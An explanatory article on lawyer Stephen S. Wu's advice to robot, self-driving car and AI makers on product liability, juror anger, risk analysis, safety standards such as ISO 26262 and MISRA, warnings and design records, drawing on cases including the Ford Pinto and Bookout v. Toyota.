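# Stephen S. Wu's advice to robotics and AI companies on safety standards and legal risk

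## Stephen S. Wu and the lawsuits he tells manufacturers to expect

Product liability is the legal responsibility of a product's makers and sellers for harm caused by its defects. In the United States, it is mostly state law and varies by state. Stephen S. Wu, a lawyer in San Jose, California, has written about it since the early 2010s for companies that make robots, self-driving cars and AI systems. He tells them that some accidents are inevitable, that lawsuits will follow, and that they should plan for the trial while still designing the product.

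Wu is a shareholder at Silicon Valley Law Group, which he joined in 2014. He advises technology companies on contracts, compliance, liability, data breaches and internal policies. According to his AIPLA profile, *Wu, Stephen*, he graduated from Harvard Law School in 1988, was the second in-house lawyer at VeriSign, an internet security company, and chaired the American Bar Association's Section of Science & Technology Law in 2010–2011. He writes for the defence side, advising companies that expect to be sued.

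Five texts carry that advice:

- *Risk Management in Commercializing Robots*, a paper for the We Robot conference of April 2013. Kate Darling summarised the session for Robohub, in *We Robot Conference* (2013).
- *Risk, Product Liability Trends, Triggers, and Insurance in Commercial Aerial Robots* (2014), a paper on drones with David Breyer, Donna Dulo and Gale Townsley.
- *Product Liability Issues in the U.S. and Associated Risk Management* (2015), a book chapter on self-driving cars and the fullest account of the law.
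- *AI Product Liability Issues and Associated Risk Management*, a chapter in an American Bar Association book. The excerpt in the magazine Business Law Today has no date, but the magazine's profile, *Stephen S. Wu*, puts the chapter in 2019.
- A 2020 article on programmed choices in unavoidable crashes.

Much of the 2019 chapter repeats the 2015 one, sometimes word for word, so the core of the advice is more than ten years old. Wu returned to part of it in a PrivacyLabs podcast, *The Future of Privacy Law in Artificial Intelligence with Stephen Wu, Esq*, recorded soon after the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. He did not discuss juries there, but he said the best client brings in a lawyer while it is still deciding what to build. Most of his clients preferred to wait until a new law was final.

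### What a plaintiff must prove

A person hurt in an accident will usually bring several claims in one suit, and Wu's 2015 chapter deals mainly with strict liability, negligence and breach of warranty. One of his examples of a defect, a weak mounting for a self-driving car's LIDAR sensor, can illustrate all three. The sensor maps the car's surroundings with laser light, and if the mounting fails, the car may suddenly lose its sensor data and crash. Wu once worked on a similar case about a conventional car. The plaintiff alleged that the metal in a tie rod, a part of the steering, was too weak and that ordinary wear had fatigued it until it broke.

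Suppose the LIDAR mounting fails and a passenger is badly hurt. The easiest claim, in Wu's view, is strict liability, which is liability for a defective product without proof that the maker was careless. Some states do not recognise it. Most follow a formula that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1965 as Section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. The passenger would have to prove that:

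- the defendant sold the car
- the defendant is in the business of selling such cars
- the car was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it left the defendant's hands
- the car reached its user without substantial change (if the owner had drilled into the mounting to fit a roof box, this would be hard to show)
- the defect was the proximate cause of the injury, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count.

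The passenger can sue almost every business in the chain of distribution, including the firm that made the bracket, the sensor supplier, the car company and the dealer.

Wu expects the main dispute to be over the word "defective". A product can be defective in three ways. A car has a manufacturing defect if the drawings call for a sound bracket but its batch left the factory with bad welds. If the drawings call for metal that is too thin, every car built to them has a design defect. Failure to warn means that the warnings or instructions did not adequately address a product's risks, for example because the manual never tells owners to have the mounting inspected after a minor collision. Wu worries most about design defects and failure to warn in self-driving cars.

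Courts use different tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Nobody expects a sensor to come loose in normal driving, so the passenger has a simple argument. That argument would be harder to make if the crash came from how the software weighed two conflicting sensor readings, because ordinary consumers have no clear expectation about that.

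The risk-utility test is whether the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Here the passenger would normally call an expert witness, who would present a sturdier bracket, explain why it would have held, and give its price. If the sturdier bracket costs a few dollars more per car, the company will find it hard to defend the thinner one. Wu also lists three less common tests. One is whether a prudent manufacturer that knew of the danger would still have sold the product, another can shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer, and the last leaves the question to the jury's discretion.

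Negligence is failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take. The passenger must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused the injury. Besides the weak bracket, the passenger needs evidence of the company's conduct, such as a vibration test that engineers skipped or a report of loose mountings that nobody followed up. The need for this evidence makes negligence the harder claim to prove and leads the passenger's lawyers to search the company's files.

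A claim for breach of warranty depends on whether the car met a promise, regardless of fault. The passenger must prove that the seller made a warranty, that the car did not meet it at the time of sale, and that injury and loss followed. The promise may be express, as when an advertisement states that the sensors will last the life of the car. The law also implies a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, and a car that loses its sensors on the road is not. If the buyer had told the dealer that the car was for rough mountain tracks and relied on the dealer's choice, the law would also imply a promise that it could handle them. Sellers have some defences that they lack under strict liability, for instance that they disclaimed the warranty or that the buyer failed to notify them of the breach.

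Owners of the same model who were never in a crash could also sue under state consumer protection laws, because the news about the mountings had lowered the value of their cars.

The usual defences do not help the company much. Manufacturers often blame careless driving, but that defence does not apply to someone who was not driving. In some states a manufacturer can argue that no safer design was technically feasible at the time of sale, but that is hard to argue about a bracket. The company would have a stronger defence if the owner had tampered with the sensor.

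Strict liability requires a product. A car is plainly a product, but whether software alone counts as one is less settled. K&L Gates reported in *AI Product Liability The Next Wave of Litigation* (2026) that the court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* treated a mass-marketed chatbot app as a product. The suit was over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used the chatbot, and the court ruled at the pleading stage, before any trial. If other courts agree, companies that sell nothing physical will also face the claims that Wu described for cars.

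### The Ford Pinto case and juror anger

These rules determine who wins, but Wu's "short answer" for why a jury would award more than $100 million to one injured person is "juror anger." In his view, when a company's conduct angers jurors, they see a very large verdict as their only way to tell it that the conduct is unacceptable. Much of the money in such verdicts can be punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish and deter the defendant.

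Wu's main example is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s. He describes the accident in the words of Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), because a plaintiff's lawyer would open the trial in much the same tone. A Pinto stalled, another car hit it from behind at 28 miles per hour, and the Pinto caught fire. The driver died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. Wu asks his readers to picture the boy sitting beside his lawyer, facing the jury throughout the trial. Wu says the jury then learned that Ford knew rear-end crashes could split the fuel tank, that an $11 part would have prevented this accident, and that Ford had left the part out after comparing its overall cost with a dollar value for the lives it would save. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which were later cut to $3.5 million.

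Justice Tamura's opinion for the California Court of Appeal in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) supports much of this. Ford had crash-tested prototypes and production cars, partly to see whether the Pinto would meet a proposed federal rule on fuel leaks. The tank leaked in tests at 21 miles per hour. The opinion lists fixes costing between $1.80 and $9.95 per car. A package of four, at $15.30, would have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car the size of the one that hit Grimshaw. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that senior management knew the results and went ahead to save money. A report Ford engineers prepared for a 1971 product meeting discussed the savings from delaying even minimal fixes.

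The opinion takes the evidence in the light most favourable to Grimshaw, as appeal courts do for the side that won the verdict, but it still differs from Wu's version in places. None of the fixes it lists with a price costs $11. The crash happened on Interstate 15 in California, whereas Mother Jones, which used invented names, put it in Minneapolis. Wu also writes that appellate courts gave Ford some relief, but the trial judge cut the punitive award, by making Grimshaw accept $3.5 million or face a new trial. The Court of Appeal affirmed that ruling, as the law firm Horvitz & Levy (2010) pointed out when a newspaper made a similar mistake.

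Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, raised more serious objections in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. The best known concerns the cost-benefit memo, which Ford wrote for federal regulators. It dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered all manufacturers' cars and light trucks. The memo estimated that changing 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would cost about $137 million and prevent 180 deaths and 180 serious burn injuries, for a total benefit of $49.5 million, using values the regulators had worked out. The trial judge did not let the plaintiffs use the memo to support punitive damages. Schwartz also noted that many American cars of the time had the tank behind the rear axle, though the Court of Appeal found that the Pinto had far less crush space there than any other American car. He also found that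 far fewer people had died in Pinto fires than critics had alleged, a correction that WardsAuto reported after repeating the older story.

So the price on a human life, which people remember best from the story, probably did not sway the jury. The failed crash tests and the cheap fixes are a more useful warning for a manufacturer. This matters because a company that makes self-driving cars cannot avoid weighing risks to life. At the 2013 conference, someone asked whether it would be a problem to release cars that were twice as good as human drivers but would still kill some people. According to Robohub, Wu answered that manufacturers would emphasise the lives they were saving.

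Wu also cites a Texas jury's award of $253.5 million against the drug company Merck. The jury had seen internal documents showing that Merck knew of the heart attack risk from its painkiller Vioxx before it began marketing it. An appeal court overturned the verdict. Wu's examples also include General Motors, where an internal email put the cost of a sturdier ignition switch at 90 cents and the saving in warranty claims at 10 to 15 cents. GM did not replace the switches, which could slip out of position and disable the airbags. Its recalls in 2014 cost nearly $4 billion.

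Wu relies on a single article, however, for the general claim that anger produces large verdicts. Robert Minick and Dorothy Kagehiro, two trial consultants, published it in July 2004 in *For the Defense*, a magazine for defence lawyers. Wu cites it in both the 2015 and 2019 chapters, and cites no other research on jurors in either discussion. Trial consultants watch many juries, and their account is plausible, but they also sell advice on how to calm jurors. The court cases cannot make up for the lack of research, because Wu chose them for their large sums and does not compare them with trials in which jurors saw equally damaging documents and awarded little.

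Both record verdicts that Wu cites also later shrank or disappeared. But a bad verdict can be expensive for a manufacturer in other ways. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million in compensation over a Toyota that had allegedly accelerated by itself, although federal investigators had found no evidence of such a flaw in Toyota's cars. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. Legal analysts thought the verdict pushed the company towards a broad settlement of its remaining cases.

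Wu suggests that during the design phase, members of the design team imagine themselves in a courtroom after a catastrophic accident, defending the engineering and business decisions they are about to make. Companies still receive similar advice. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Jorge Monroy of Verdict Insight Partners tells companies with autonomous AI systems to document their risk controls, because jurors may treat a system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

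## Analysing the risks and applying safety standards

Wu suggests that a design team picture itself in court, where it would have to defend its work. In his 2019 chapter, he writes that any proactive approach to safety should begin with a thorough risk analysis, done while the results can still change the design. He describes the analysis in only a few sentences and refers manufacturers to technical standards for guidance.

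### Wu's risk analysis, step by step

The team first lists the problems that could arise. Wu's 2015 chapter gives a starting list for self-driving cars. Some entries are ordinary car faults, such as thin metal or a centre of gravity so high that the car rolls over. Others arise from autonomous driving, such as sensor data that arrives too slowly, software that fails to recognise a pedestrian, or a car that hands control back to its driver without a proper alert. The testing company Intertek (2026) warns robot makers not to leave out maintenance, recovery after a fault, and disposal, because people often work very close to the machine at those times.

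For each problem, the team then estimates how likely it is, how often it would happen and how much harm it would do. Likelihood is easy to underestimate for a product that sells in large numbers. Koopman (2014) gives an example in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*. Suppose a chip in a car has a random hardware fault once in 100,000 hours, and 2% of those faults are dangerous. That is 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours, which a test driver would probably never see. But Toyota built about 430,000 Camrys a year. If each runs for an hour a day, one model year's cars run for about 157 million hours annually and have about 31 dangerous faults, or one every 12 days. Koopman's figures are approximate, and he notes that fail-safes catch some of these faults.

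New products have no accident history to base such estimates on. In a 2014 paper on commercial drones, Breyer and colleagues, including Wu, called the risk to manufacturers and operators entirely unknown for this reason. The first ratings for a new robot are therefore partly guesswork, and the team should correct them as test results and field reports come in.

Next, the team reviews the design using the results, ranks the risks and deals with the most significant first. For the LIDAR mounting, it could specify a thicker bracket, add a second sensor elsewhere on the car, or program the car to slow down and stop when it stops receiving sensor data.

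Wu quotes trial consultants who recommend showing jurors "all of the testing, checking, and follow-up actions", though he does not list testing as a separate step. But testing cannot replace risk analysis. According to Koopman, Toyota drove about 35 million miles in system-level tests and spent another 11 million hours testing software modules. He estimates that this came to perhaps one or two hours per vehicle produced. Customers would drive the cars thousands of times longer, so they would be the first to encounter many of the rare faults.

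### Information security and the supply chain

In his 2013 conference paper, Wu drew attention to two risks that robot makers might not consider enough. Robohub summarised them as information security, including hacking and data privacy, and the supply chain, including financial fraud, security and reliability.

A defect or security flaw can affect every unit at once, which a team would miss if it estimated harm one unit at a time. In the 2019 chapter, Wu imagines regional centres that dispatch and navigate all the self-driving cars in a metropolitan area. He writes that if a sudden defect made all of them crash together in New York, the harm could easily exceed that of the September 11 attacks. He thinks a cyber attack could also cause simultaneous accidents.

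Wu warns in his 2015 chapter that counterfeit or defective components from suppliers may introduce manufacturing defects. In Risk & Insurance's *Robotics in the Workplace*, he says that to find the cause of a robot accident, he would consider where the robot was working, then the makers of the hardware, firmware, operating system, application software and subcomponents, and finally any data provider, such as a mapping service. A manufacturer could go through the same list before launch and ask what would happen if each supplier's part failed.

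Lawyers still give similar warnings. In *Connected robots, connected risk*, its outlook for 2026, the law firm MLT Aikins describes cybersecurity and safety as deeply intertwined. It also expects liability to be harder to manage because responsibility is divided along the supply chain.

### The four standards on Wu's list

Wu names the same four standards, or sets of standards, in 2015 and 2019. All are voluntary, meaning that no law requires companies to follow them. Neither list includes a standard devoted to information security or one from the IEEE, a large engineering association.

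ISO 31000 describes a process for managing any kind of risk in any organisation. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The organisation decides what the assessment will cover and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies, analyses and evaluates the risks, treats them, and monitors the results. Wu's steps follow much the same order. ISO 31000 contains no engineering requirements, so a company that followed it alone could show a jury an orderly process but would have no technical benchmark for its brakes or steering.

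**The MISRA guidelines** come from the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association. Wu refers to its "software development guidelines", a phrase that best fits a 1994 document on the whole process of developing vehicle software. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more that document requires developers to do. MISRA also publishes MISRA C, a narrower set of rules for writing programs in the C language. The 1998 edition has 93 required and 34 advisory rules, according to EDN's *Toyota's killer firmware*. One MISRA C rule bans recursion, in which a function calls itself, which can make a program run out of memory.

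IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electronics and software working correctly or failing safely. Engineers identify each safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when someone opens a gate, and give it a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function in continuous use, level 1 means less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and level 4 means less than one per 100 million hours. Intertek reports that robot makers often assume a control system performs as required without checking how reliable its components are or whether it can detect and tolerate faults.

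**ISO 26262** adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. In the concept phase, set out in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), engineers define the system, analyse its hazards and decide in outline how to keep it safe. A later edition has replaced that text but retains the phase. In its own research, the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), applied the concept phase to a generic system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. Carmakers do not have to use the standard. As Koopman pointed out in 2014, US cars need no safety certification, and the federal standards did not cover typical software safety questions.

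### An ISO 26262 rating

Wu asks manufacturers to consider likelihood and impact. Under ISO 26262, engineers do not start by estimating how likely a fault is. They assume that it happens and rate three things:

- severity, from 0 to 3: how badly it could injure people
- exposure, from 0 to 4: how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous
- controllability, from 0 to 3: how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm.

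The three ratings together give a level from A, the lowest, to D, the highest, which determines how unlikely engineers must make the fault. Hazards that rate below A need only ordinary quality management.

Wu gives the example of a weak LIDAR mounting but does not work through a rating. The illustration below places this mounting first in a car at highway speed and then in a slow shuttle with an attendant on board. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctioning electronics, so the engineers would rate the sudden loss of sensor data and leave the strength of the mounting to mechanical engineering.

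| | Car at highway speed | Slow shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3: people may well die | 2: severe injuries, but victims would probably survive |
| Exposure | 4: the car often drives at this speed | 4: the shuttle is usually among pedestrians |
| Controllability | 3: few people could prevent the crash | 2: the attendant could usually stop in time |
| Level | D | B |

The standard has a table for looking up the level, but adding the ratings gives the same answer as long as none is zero. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. The car scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is level D, and the shuttle scores 2 + 4 + 2 = 8, which is level B. If the operator later removed the attendant, the shuttle's controllability rating would probably rise to 3, raising its level to C. A plaintiff's expert would look closely at assumptions like this one, because an optimistic rating saves the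 company work.

The level makes a large difference to that work:

- **Hardware.** At level D, random hardware failures must defeat the safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. At level B the figure is once in 10 million hours, and it is only a recommendation.
- **Software tests.** At level B, the standard strongly recommends tests that exercise every branch of the program. At level D, it also strongly recommends showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.
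- **Independent assessment.** At level D, the assessors must be independent of the department that developed the system. At level B, the standard recommends an assessment but does not require one.

Engineers can also split a level D requirement between two parts of the system and build each to level B, if the parts are sufficiently independent. Two LIDAR sensors might qualify, but not if both are mounted on the same weak bracket.

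### Software standards at trial: *Bookout v. Toyota*

In the Oklahoma case that ended in a $3 million award against Toyota in 2013, the plaintiffs' experts compared the company's software with industry standards. Yoshida (2013), in *Toyota Case*, reported that several hundred lawsuits claimed that Toyotas had accelerated by themselves, and that the Oklahoma case was the first in which a jury heard extensive evidence from specialists in embedded systems, the computers built into machines.

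Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in September 2007 when her 2005 Toyota Camry would not slow down. She pulled the parking brake, and the car left a 150-foot skid mark before it hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota blamed driver error, and its lawyer suggested that Bookout had pumped the accelerator instead of the brake. The plaintiffs blamed the electronic throttle control. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) shows that they sued both Toyota and Aisan Industry, a parts maker.

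One of their experts, the software engineer Michael Barr, measured the code against MISRA's rules. He and his team had access to it in a secure room for about 18 months. He found 81,514 violations of the 2004 edition of MISRA C, according to an account of the testimony published by the firm Safety Research & Strategies (2013). NASA, which had examined the software for federal regulators, had checked 35 of the rules and found 7,134 violations. In *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides he prepared for the trial, Barr added that Toyota's own coding standard contained only 11 MISRA C rules and that the code broke five of them. He also noted that Toyota had said publicly between 2002 and 2004 that it followed MISRA C. Koopman, the plaintiffs' other software expert, discusses the broader MISRA development guidelines in his 2014 slides and writes that Toyota did not claim to have followed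 them.

The number of violations is a poor measure of danger. EDN notes that the 1998 edition was in effect when Toyota originally wrote the code, so Barr counted violations of a later edition. Most of the violations NASA found concerned macros, which are named shortcuts for pieces of code. Toyota's data suggested one major bug for every 30 violations, but the data came from entertainment and navigation software. That ratio would predict about 2,700 major bugs in the throttle code, far more than either expert described.

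Barr's evidence about the design was more damaging. One program task controlled the throttle and also ran many of the fail-safes, so those fail-safes stopped working if the task stopped. A single changed bit in the computer's memory could stop the task. In one test, the car accelerated for 30 seconds to more than 90 miles per hour after the task had stopped, and no fail-safe intervened. Barr proposed having a second chip reset the computer whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. He put the added cost per car at zero because the chip already had the memory and inputs it needed. Under the risk-utility test, a free and feasible safety feature is strong evidence for a plaintiff.

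That second chip came from a supplier, Denso. Toyota had no copy of the chip's source code and had not reviewed the software, although the chip was supposed to catch failures in the main computer. Wu had raised this kind of supply chain risk with robot makers a few months before the trial.

Even so, Barr could not identify with certainty which software defect had caused the crash, and the plaintiffs' lawyer thought the verdict rested partly on the skid marks, which showed that Bookout had been braking. So the jury may well have decided against Toyota without giving much weight to MISRA. The trial still shows that a company cannot keep voluntary standards out of court by choosing not to follow them. Wu's 2015 chapter recounts Barr's findings but does not connect them with the MISRA guidelines it lists.

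### Following the standards and going beyond them

Wu gives two reasons for basing a safety programme on international standards. The standards make the programme more credible, and they give the company a ready framework of specific safeguards and checks, which is easier to put in place and assess than one it invents. Barr's evidence supports the second reason. He blamed Toyota's incomplete analysis of how its system could fail on the lack of a formal safety process, and he found no bug-tracking system.

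Wu also warns that following standards may not protect a manufacturer, "whether in front of a jury or as a matter of law", so he advises companies to do more than the standards require. Jurors may suspect that an industry set its own standards too low, and they expect a manufacturer to know more about its product than an ordinary reasonable person would. The evidence for both points is thin, because he relies on the same trial consultants' article that he uses for his account of juror anger.

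He does not specify which minimum he means or how far above it a company should go. A US carmaker that follows ISO 26262 already does more than the law requires, but if its competitors follow the standard too, it does no more than is usual in the industry. The risk analysis can help because it shows where extra effort would prevent the most harm. The shuttle company, for example, could meet the level C requirements for loss of sensor data even though its own rating was B. That would also protect the company if a court later found that it had expected too much of the attendant.

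Wu suggests that manufacturers can also work together to help write safety and security standards, share information about good practice, and form purchasing groups large enough to demand safer components from suppliers. He adds that this cooperation may raise antitrust issues.

This is in some tension with his warning that jurors may distrust a standard because manufacturers helped write it. A company that joins a standards committee should expect a plaintiff's lawyer to ask whether it argued for stricter or weaker rules. Its case would be stronger if safety researchers and other outsiders had also taken part.

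### What a company would add in 2026

The standards on Wu's list are still in use, but a company starting now would need others as well. ISO 26262 is also being revised. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (January 2024) forecast a third edition for 2027. A 12-week ballot on one part of the draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, opened on 14 October 2026. This part covers supporting processes, including how companies divide safety work when they develop a system together. It exempts systems already on sale or under development when the new edition appears.

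The draft part does not address nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing has broken. A LIDAR sensor may work exactly as designed and still miss a pedestrian in fog. Under **ISO 21448**, published in 2022, engineers look for conditions in which a correctly working system would behave dangerously, then improve the design or restrict where the vehicle may drive. Several of the software defects that most worried Wu in 2015, such as poor pattern recognition, fall mainly under this standard.

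**UL 4600**, first published in 2020, is for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The company writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. Koopman, who had testified against Toyota, led the drafting. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) invited comments on a federal framework that would draw on work from inside and outside government. Carmakers can now use ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard on cybersecurity in road vehicles, for the security risks that Wu raised in 2013.

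The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the workplace installation around it. The trade publication Robotics 24/7 reported that the revision clarified requirements for robots that work beside people, tools attached to robot arms, and cybersecurity.

**ISO/IEC 42001**, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages the AI it develops or uses. It requires policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits, and a company can obtain a certificate for meeting it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Build a Trustworthy AI Governance Roadmap Aligned with ISO 42001* recommends it as a basis for AI governance. Like ISO 31000, the standard concerns the organisation's processes, so a jury could not determine from a certificate whether a particular robot was safe.

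Robots that must balance, such as humanoids, need different safeguards. Cutting the power stops most factory robots safely, but a two-legged robot without power may fall on someone. **ISO 25785-1** is meant to cover industrial mobile robots of this kind, but it was still being drafted in 2025. Until it is finished, a humanoid maker has to work out for itself how the robot should stop, where it could fall, and how to keep people out of the way.

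## Warnings, records, insurance and programmed crash choices

### Warnings and handing back control

A manufacturer has to tell users about the hazards that remain after its engineers have done all they reasonably can. In his 2015 chapter, Wu writes that a plaintiff who claims failure to warn would need to prove either that the warnings did not adequately reduce those risks or that the instructions did not adequately explain how to use the product.

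Wu gives failure-to-warn claims only a short paragraph, and none of the advice at the end of the chapter deals with warnings. He writes far more about design and records.

Wu's most useful example is a car that returns control to its driver without a proper alert or a safe handover. He treats this as a software defect. A warning in the manual to stay ready would not help a driver whose car gave no alert.

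In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), law professor Gary Marchant and computer scientist Rida Bazzi describe systems that tell the driver to take over, monitor the response, and pull the car off the road if the driver does nothing. They find it hard to see how the maker of such a system could be liable for failing to warn the driver if the system works as intended. They also think a manufacturer faces little legal risk if it warns about conditions where accidents are foreseeable, such as bad weather and roadworks.

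Some lawyers have suggested a much broader warning to every buyer that self-driving cars can crash, like the cancer warnings on cigarette packets. Marchant and Bazzi see several problems with this. The warning would reach the buyer but not a pedestrian or a passenger. A plaintiff's expert would say it should have described the particular failure that caused the accident. The warning would also undercut the company's message that its cars are safer than human drivers.

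Under the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability, a manufacturer that can reasonably design out a risk must do so rather than rely on a warning, because users may be inattentive or ignore what they read. Jurors seem to think similarly. Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025) reported that a jury held Tesla partly to blame for a fatal crash because the company had not done enough to stop the driver from misusing Autopilot.

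### Records of design decisions

A company may have to explain a design decision years after making it. Its engineers can testify, but Wu warns in his 2019 chapter that jurors may find their testimony self-serving and disbelieve it. Documents from the design process can corroborate the testimony because the engineers wrote them before any accident. Wu also says in his 2015 chapter that good records show a jury that the manufacturer cares about safety.

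Wu does not set out what a record should contain. For the alert that hands control back to the driver, a useful entry might look like this (the car and the figures are invented):

- **Hazard:** The car reaches roadworks that it cannot handle and asks the driver to take over. The driver is looking at a phone and does not notice.
- **Options:** (a) a chime and a dashboard light; (b) option a with a vibrating seat; (c) option b, and the car stops on the shoulder if the driver does not respond within ten seconds.
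- **Tests:** In a simulator, 11 of 60 drivers missed the alert in option a and 3 missed it in option b. On a test track, the car stopped safely in 198 of 200 runs without a driver response. In the other two it stopped partly in the lane. Engineers fixed the fault and repeated all 200 runs without a failure.
- **Reason:** The team chose option c because some drivers missed every alert it tried. This delayed the launch by four months.
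- **Approval:** The names of the chief engineer and the safety manager, the date, and any objections from the team.

The two failed runs belong in the entry because they show that the company found a problem and fixed it. A file with only good results would look as if someone had written it for a jury. But if the entry had ended with the failed runs, it would have helped the plaintiff by showing that the company knew about the fault and sold the car anyway.

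The company must also decide how long to keep its files. Wu writes that destroying all design documents of a certain age may be as bad as keeping too many. Many cars stay on the road for more than a decade, so a rule that deleted all design files after five years would remove this entry while drivers were still using the alert. But a company that keeps every draft and email gives the plaintiff's lawyers more material to search for a careless remark. Wu recommends archiving the right documents, which means choosing them while people still remember why they matter. Once a company expects a particular lawsuit, it has much less choice about what to delete, because US courts can penalise a party that destroys relevant evidence.

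### Files that put a price on lives

The same file can also hurt the company, as the Pinto memo hurt Ford in public opinion. In 1973 an engineer, Edward Ivey, wrote a memo for General Motors on deaths in fuel fires. He valued each death at $200,000 and calculated that preventing the fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. He also wrote that a human fatality is "really beyond value".

A Los Angeles jury saw the memo 26 years later, in a case about a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu that a speeding drunk driver had hit from behind. The fire severely burned the six people in the car. The plaintiffs said a safer position for the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. Marchant and Bazzi note that there is no evidence that GM ever used the memo in its decisions.

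The economist W. Kip Viscusi thinks the calculation was wrong as well as damaging. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015), he reworks it with a value of $7 million per life, a typical research estimate around the time of the trial, and gets a benefit of $77 per car. Ivey's own method would then have favoured moving the tank.

In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), Viscusi tested whether jurors would be more lenient toward a company that had done a proper cost-benefit analysis. Each of 489 people eligible for jury service read one version of a case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. In the versions compared here, a safer design would have cost $40 million, or $400 per car, and prevented ten expected deaths, at $4 million per life saved. Participants learned that a court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation and that the company had since changed the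 design. They then read standard instructions on punitive damages and decided whether to award any and how much. A sequel, Viscusi (2002), added two versions and 206 participants.

| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued a life at $800,000, the amount of compensation | About the same | $3.5 million |
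| Valued a life at $3 million, the figure the car safety regulator used | No lower | $10 million |
| Had an analysis by a staff engineer but never used it (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained that similar analyses had led to other safety improvements (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

Participants set the largest median award against the company that used the regulator's figure, even though its decision not to make the change was correct by the regulator's method, because the change cost $4 million per life and the analysis valued a life at $3 million. Viscusi suggests that participants took the $3 million as a number they had to exceed to make the company care more about safety. The unused analysis resembles Ivey's memo, and telling participants that nobody had relied on the analysis did not help the company much. The explanation in the last version worked best, but only about a hundred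 people read it, so part of the fall from 85% to 76% may be chance.

Even when the company made no analysis, 85% of participants still wanted to punish it. Viscusi believes that verdicts like the one over the Malibu have nonetheless discouraged carmakers from studying safety openly. He found no safety study of the ignition switch in GM's 315-page report on that defect, and GM had told its staff to avoid the word "defect". He proposes a legal safe harbour. If a company followed the federal government's method and a safety feature failed the test, the company could use the analysis in its defence, but the plaintiff could not introduce it separately. The company would lose this protection if the feature passed and the company left it out anyway.

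Other scholars doubt how much these experiments reveal about real trials. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* (2000), accepts that the effect may exist but argues that such simulations cannot measure its size in court. Viscusi's participants also answered alone, whereas jurors deliberate. It is also unclear whether the participants made a mistake. MacCoun suggests that their values may have differed from a risk analyst's, and a person can understand the arithmetic and still object to trading lives for money.

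Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticises a book that includes Viscusi's research. He objects that several of its experiments used short case summaries weighted towards the plaintiff, and notes that Exxon largely funded the work. He also reports that in actual trials, Florida's state courts averaged about 23 punitive awards a year from 1989 to 1998. Slightly over 7% of those were in product liability cases, which is one or two a year in a large state.

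Viscusi tested cost-benefit analyses, most of which put a price on a life, whereas the risk analysis Wu recommends ranks hazards by likelihood and harm and needs no such price. But even a plain list of hazards shows that the company knew about them. After a trial over GM pickup trucks, jurors kept telling an interviewer that "they knew". The safest entry for a known hazard therefore also records what the company did about it. If the company rejected a safety feature because of its cost, the file should explain what the company did instead and why it expected that to prevent more harm.

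### What juries may do with self-driving cars

Marchant and Bazzi expect juries to award punitive damages against makers of self-driving cars more often, and in larger amounts, than in past car cases. People tend to overestimate risks that are new and outside their control. Jurors also know how the accident happened, which makes it seem easier to foresee than it was. The plaintiff's expert may be able to show that a few extra lines of code would have prevented the accident, at almost no cost per car.

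Marketing can make this worse. In experiments, people reacted more angrily to harm from a product that had promised to protect them, such as an air bag, than to the same harm from another source. A company that advertises zero accidents risks this reaction.

Jurors' habit of counting accidents and ignoring the number of trips may help manufacturers. In another experiment, participants judged two chemical companies equally reckless, although one had two accidents in 10,000 trips and the other had two in 50,000. If a software update stops an accident from recurring across the fleet, the number of accidents should stay low.

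The Tesla verdict fits the forecast so far. Carrier Management (2025) reported $200 million in punitive damages, on top of Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. But this is a single case, and Autopilot required the driver to supervise the car.

Marchant and Bazzi also cite an analysis that found punitive damages most often result when a manufacturer gathers too little safety information, leaves a known danger uncorrected, or knowingly misleads the public about safety. They write that a manufacturer that can document that it did none of these will usually avoid such awards. This supports Wu's advice on records better than anything he cites.

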